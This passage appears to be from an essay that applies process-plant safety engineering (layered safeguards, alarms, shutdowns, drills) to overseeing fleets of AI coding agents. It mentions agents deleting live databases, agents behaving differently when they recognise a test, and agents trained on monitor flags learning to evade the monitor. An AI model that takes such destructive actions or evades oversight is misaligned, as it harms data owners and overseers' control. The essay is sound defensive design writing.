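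### Protection that works without the overseer

After the Milford Haven explosion, HSE recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to an alarm. Plants therefore have automatic shutdowns and relief valves as well. Layers-of-protection analysis estimates how often an accident will get past all the safeguards:

*w<sub>HE</sub>* = *w<sub>IE</sub>* × *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × …

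Here *w<sub>HE</sub>* is the yearly frequency of the accident, *w<sub>IE</sub>* is the frequency of the event that could start it, and each *p* is the chance that one safeguard fails. According to *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), the safeguards have to be independent of each other and of the event that starts the accident.

Suppose agents try to delete a live database twice a year. An automatic block fails one time in 100 and the overseer one time in ten. If the two are independent, a deletion succeeds

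2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002

times a year, or once in 500 years. But suppose both rely on the same list of live databases, and there is a 2% chance that the one under threat is missing from it. Both safeguards then fail together at least 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls instruments as "a fallible operator", not as a safety device. Checks that don't depend on the model screen every request and reject any outside the permitted limits before it reaches the equipment. By default an agent can only read a named set of values, and it can change only the ones its task requires. Foster likewise argues that, for agents in general, a small, trusted system outside the agent should make dangerous actions impossible, because there may be no way to prove that the agent will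 never decide to take one.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks actions that are always forbidden, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The software judges each action by how much damage it could do and whether anyone can undo it. The software can misjudge an action, because a harmless-looking script can contain a deletion. The final safeguard should therefore be at the database, which can refuse a deletion whatever command led to it. If PocketOS's hosting company had waited 24 hours before carrying out any deletion, the founder could have cancelled this one and kept the data, even with nobody supervising the agent.

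### Failures that nobody listed

Fixed alarm limits and written responses work well in plants because engineers know which variables to measure. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) relies on such knowledge to let a language model respond to alarms in a simulated chemical plant. The model must choose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action from a fixed set, and it can make at most 12 decisions in 48 hours.

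Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose coding agent. Foster explains that these agents decide what to do while running, so there is no complete plan to inspect beforehand. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond experiments because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe. Companies usually respond by restricting the agents until a conventional assessment is possible, which also limits what the agents can be used for.

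Plants also fail in ways their procedures don't cover, as Longford did, but a company with a fleet of agents has to expect such failures much more often.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests broader triggers for calling in a person: uncertainty, unfamiliar conditions, high stakes and gradual drift from the intended course. Uncertainty is the least reliable of these, because an agent can be confident and wrong. Almost everything is unfamiliar in a new project, so that trigger may produce many false alarms. High stakes are easier to detect, since software can check what an action affects. For example, a company can list its databases and have software check for actions that affect them, even though it can't list every way a database could be lost.

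Written responses also have to be more general. The overseer might start every response by pausing the agent, saving its record and revoking its access, and then check whether other agents are doing the same thing. These steps limit the damage while the overseer works out what went wrong, which takes most of the time.

### How agents differ from pumps and tanks

A tank takes time to fill, so engineers can set its alarm well below the overflow level. An agent can delete something without any gradual buildup, so alerts have to be triggered by earlier steps that are usually harmless, such as searching for passwords.

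Agents that use the same model can make the same mistake for the same reason, so an overseer who confirms one error should search the fleet for similar ones. Using two models would reduce the chance that every agent fails at once, but the overseer would have to learn how both behave.

An engineer can check an alarm by sending it a false high reading. Tempting an agent to do something forbidden is a similar test, but it may show only how the agent behaves when it recognises that it is being tested. Using alarms as feedback can also be risky. Plant engineers use alarm counts to improve the process, but an agent trained to produce fewer flags could learn to avoid the monitor and keep the bad behaviour. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping safety monitors' scores out of the agents' training.

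### What is easier with agents than with a refinery

Shutting down a refinery is expensive and can create new dangers, as it did at Toledo, but most agents can stop between steps and continue later. A company could therefore pause its whole fleet whenever the oldest alert has waited too long, without asking anyone to use stop-work authority under pressure. Exceptions include agents halfway through a change to a shared database. Foster also points out that stopping an agent can lose what it has learned about a task, so the software should save that first.

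Failures are also easier to rehearse with AI agents than in a refinery. A company can copy its agents into a sandbox and switch off the login service, whereas a refinery can't flood a drum with naphtha to see how its staff respond. The company can repeat the same failure hundreds of times, which is useful because, as Reid and colleagues note, an agent system that starts from the same state doesn't always produce the same result. The overseer can't take part in every run, but even an hour's drill each week would provide some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation takes away.
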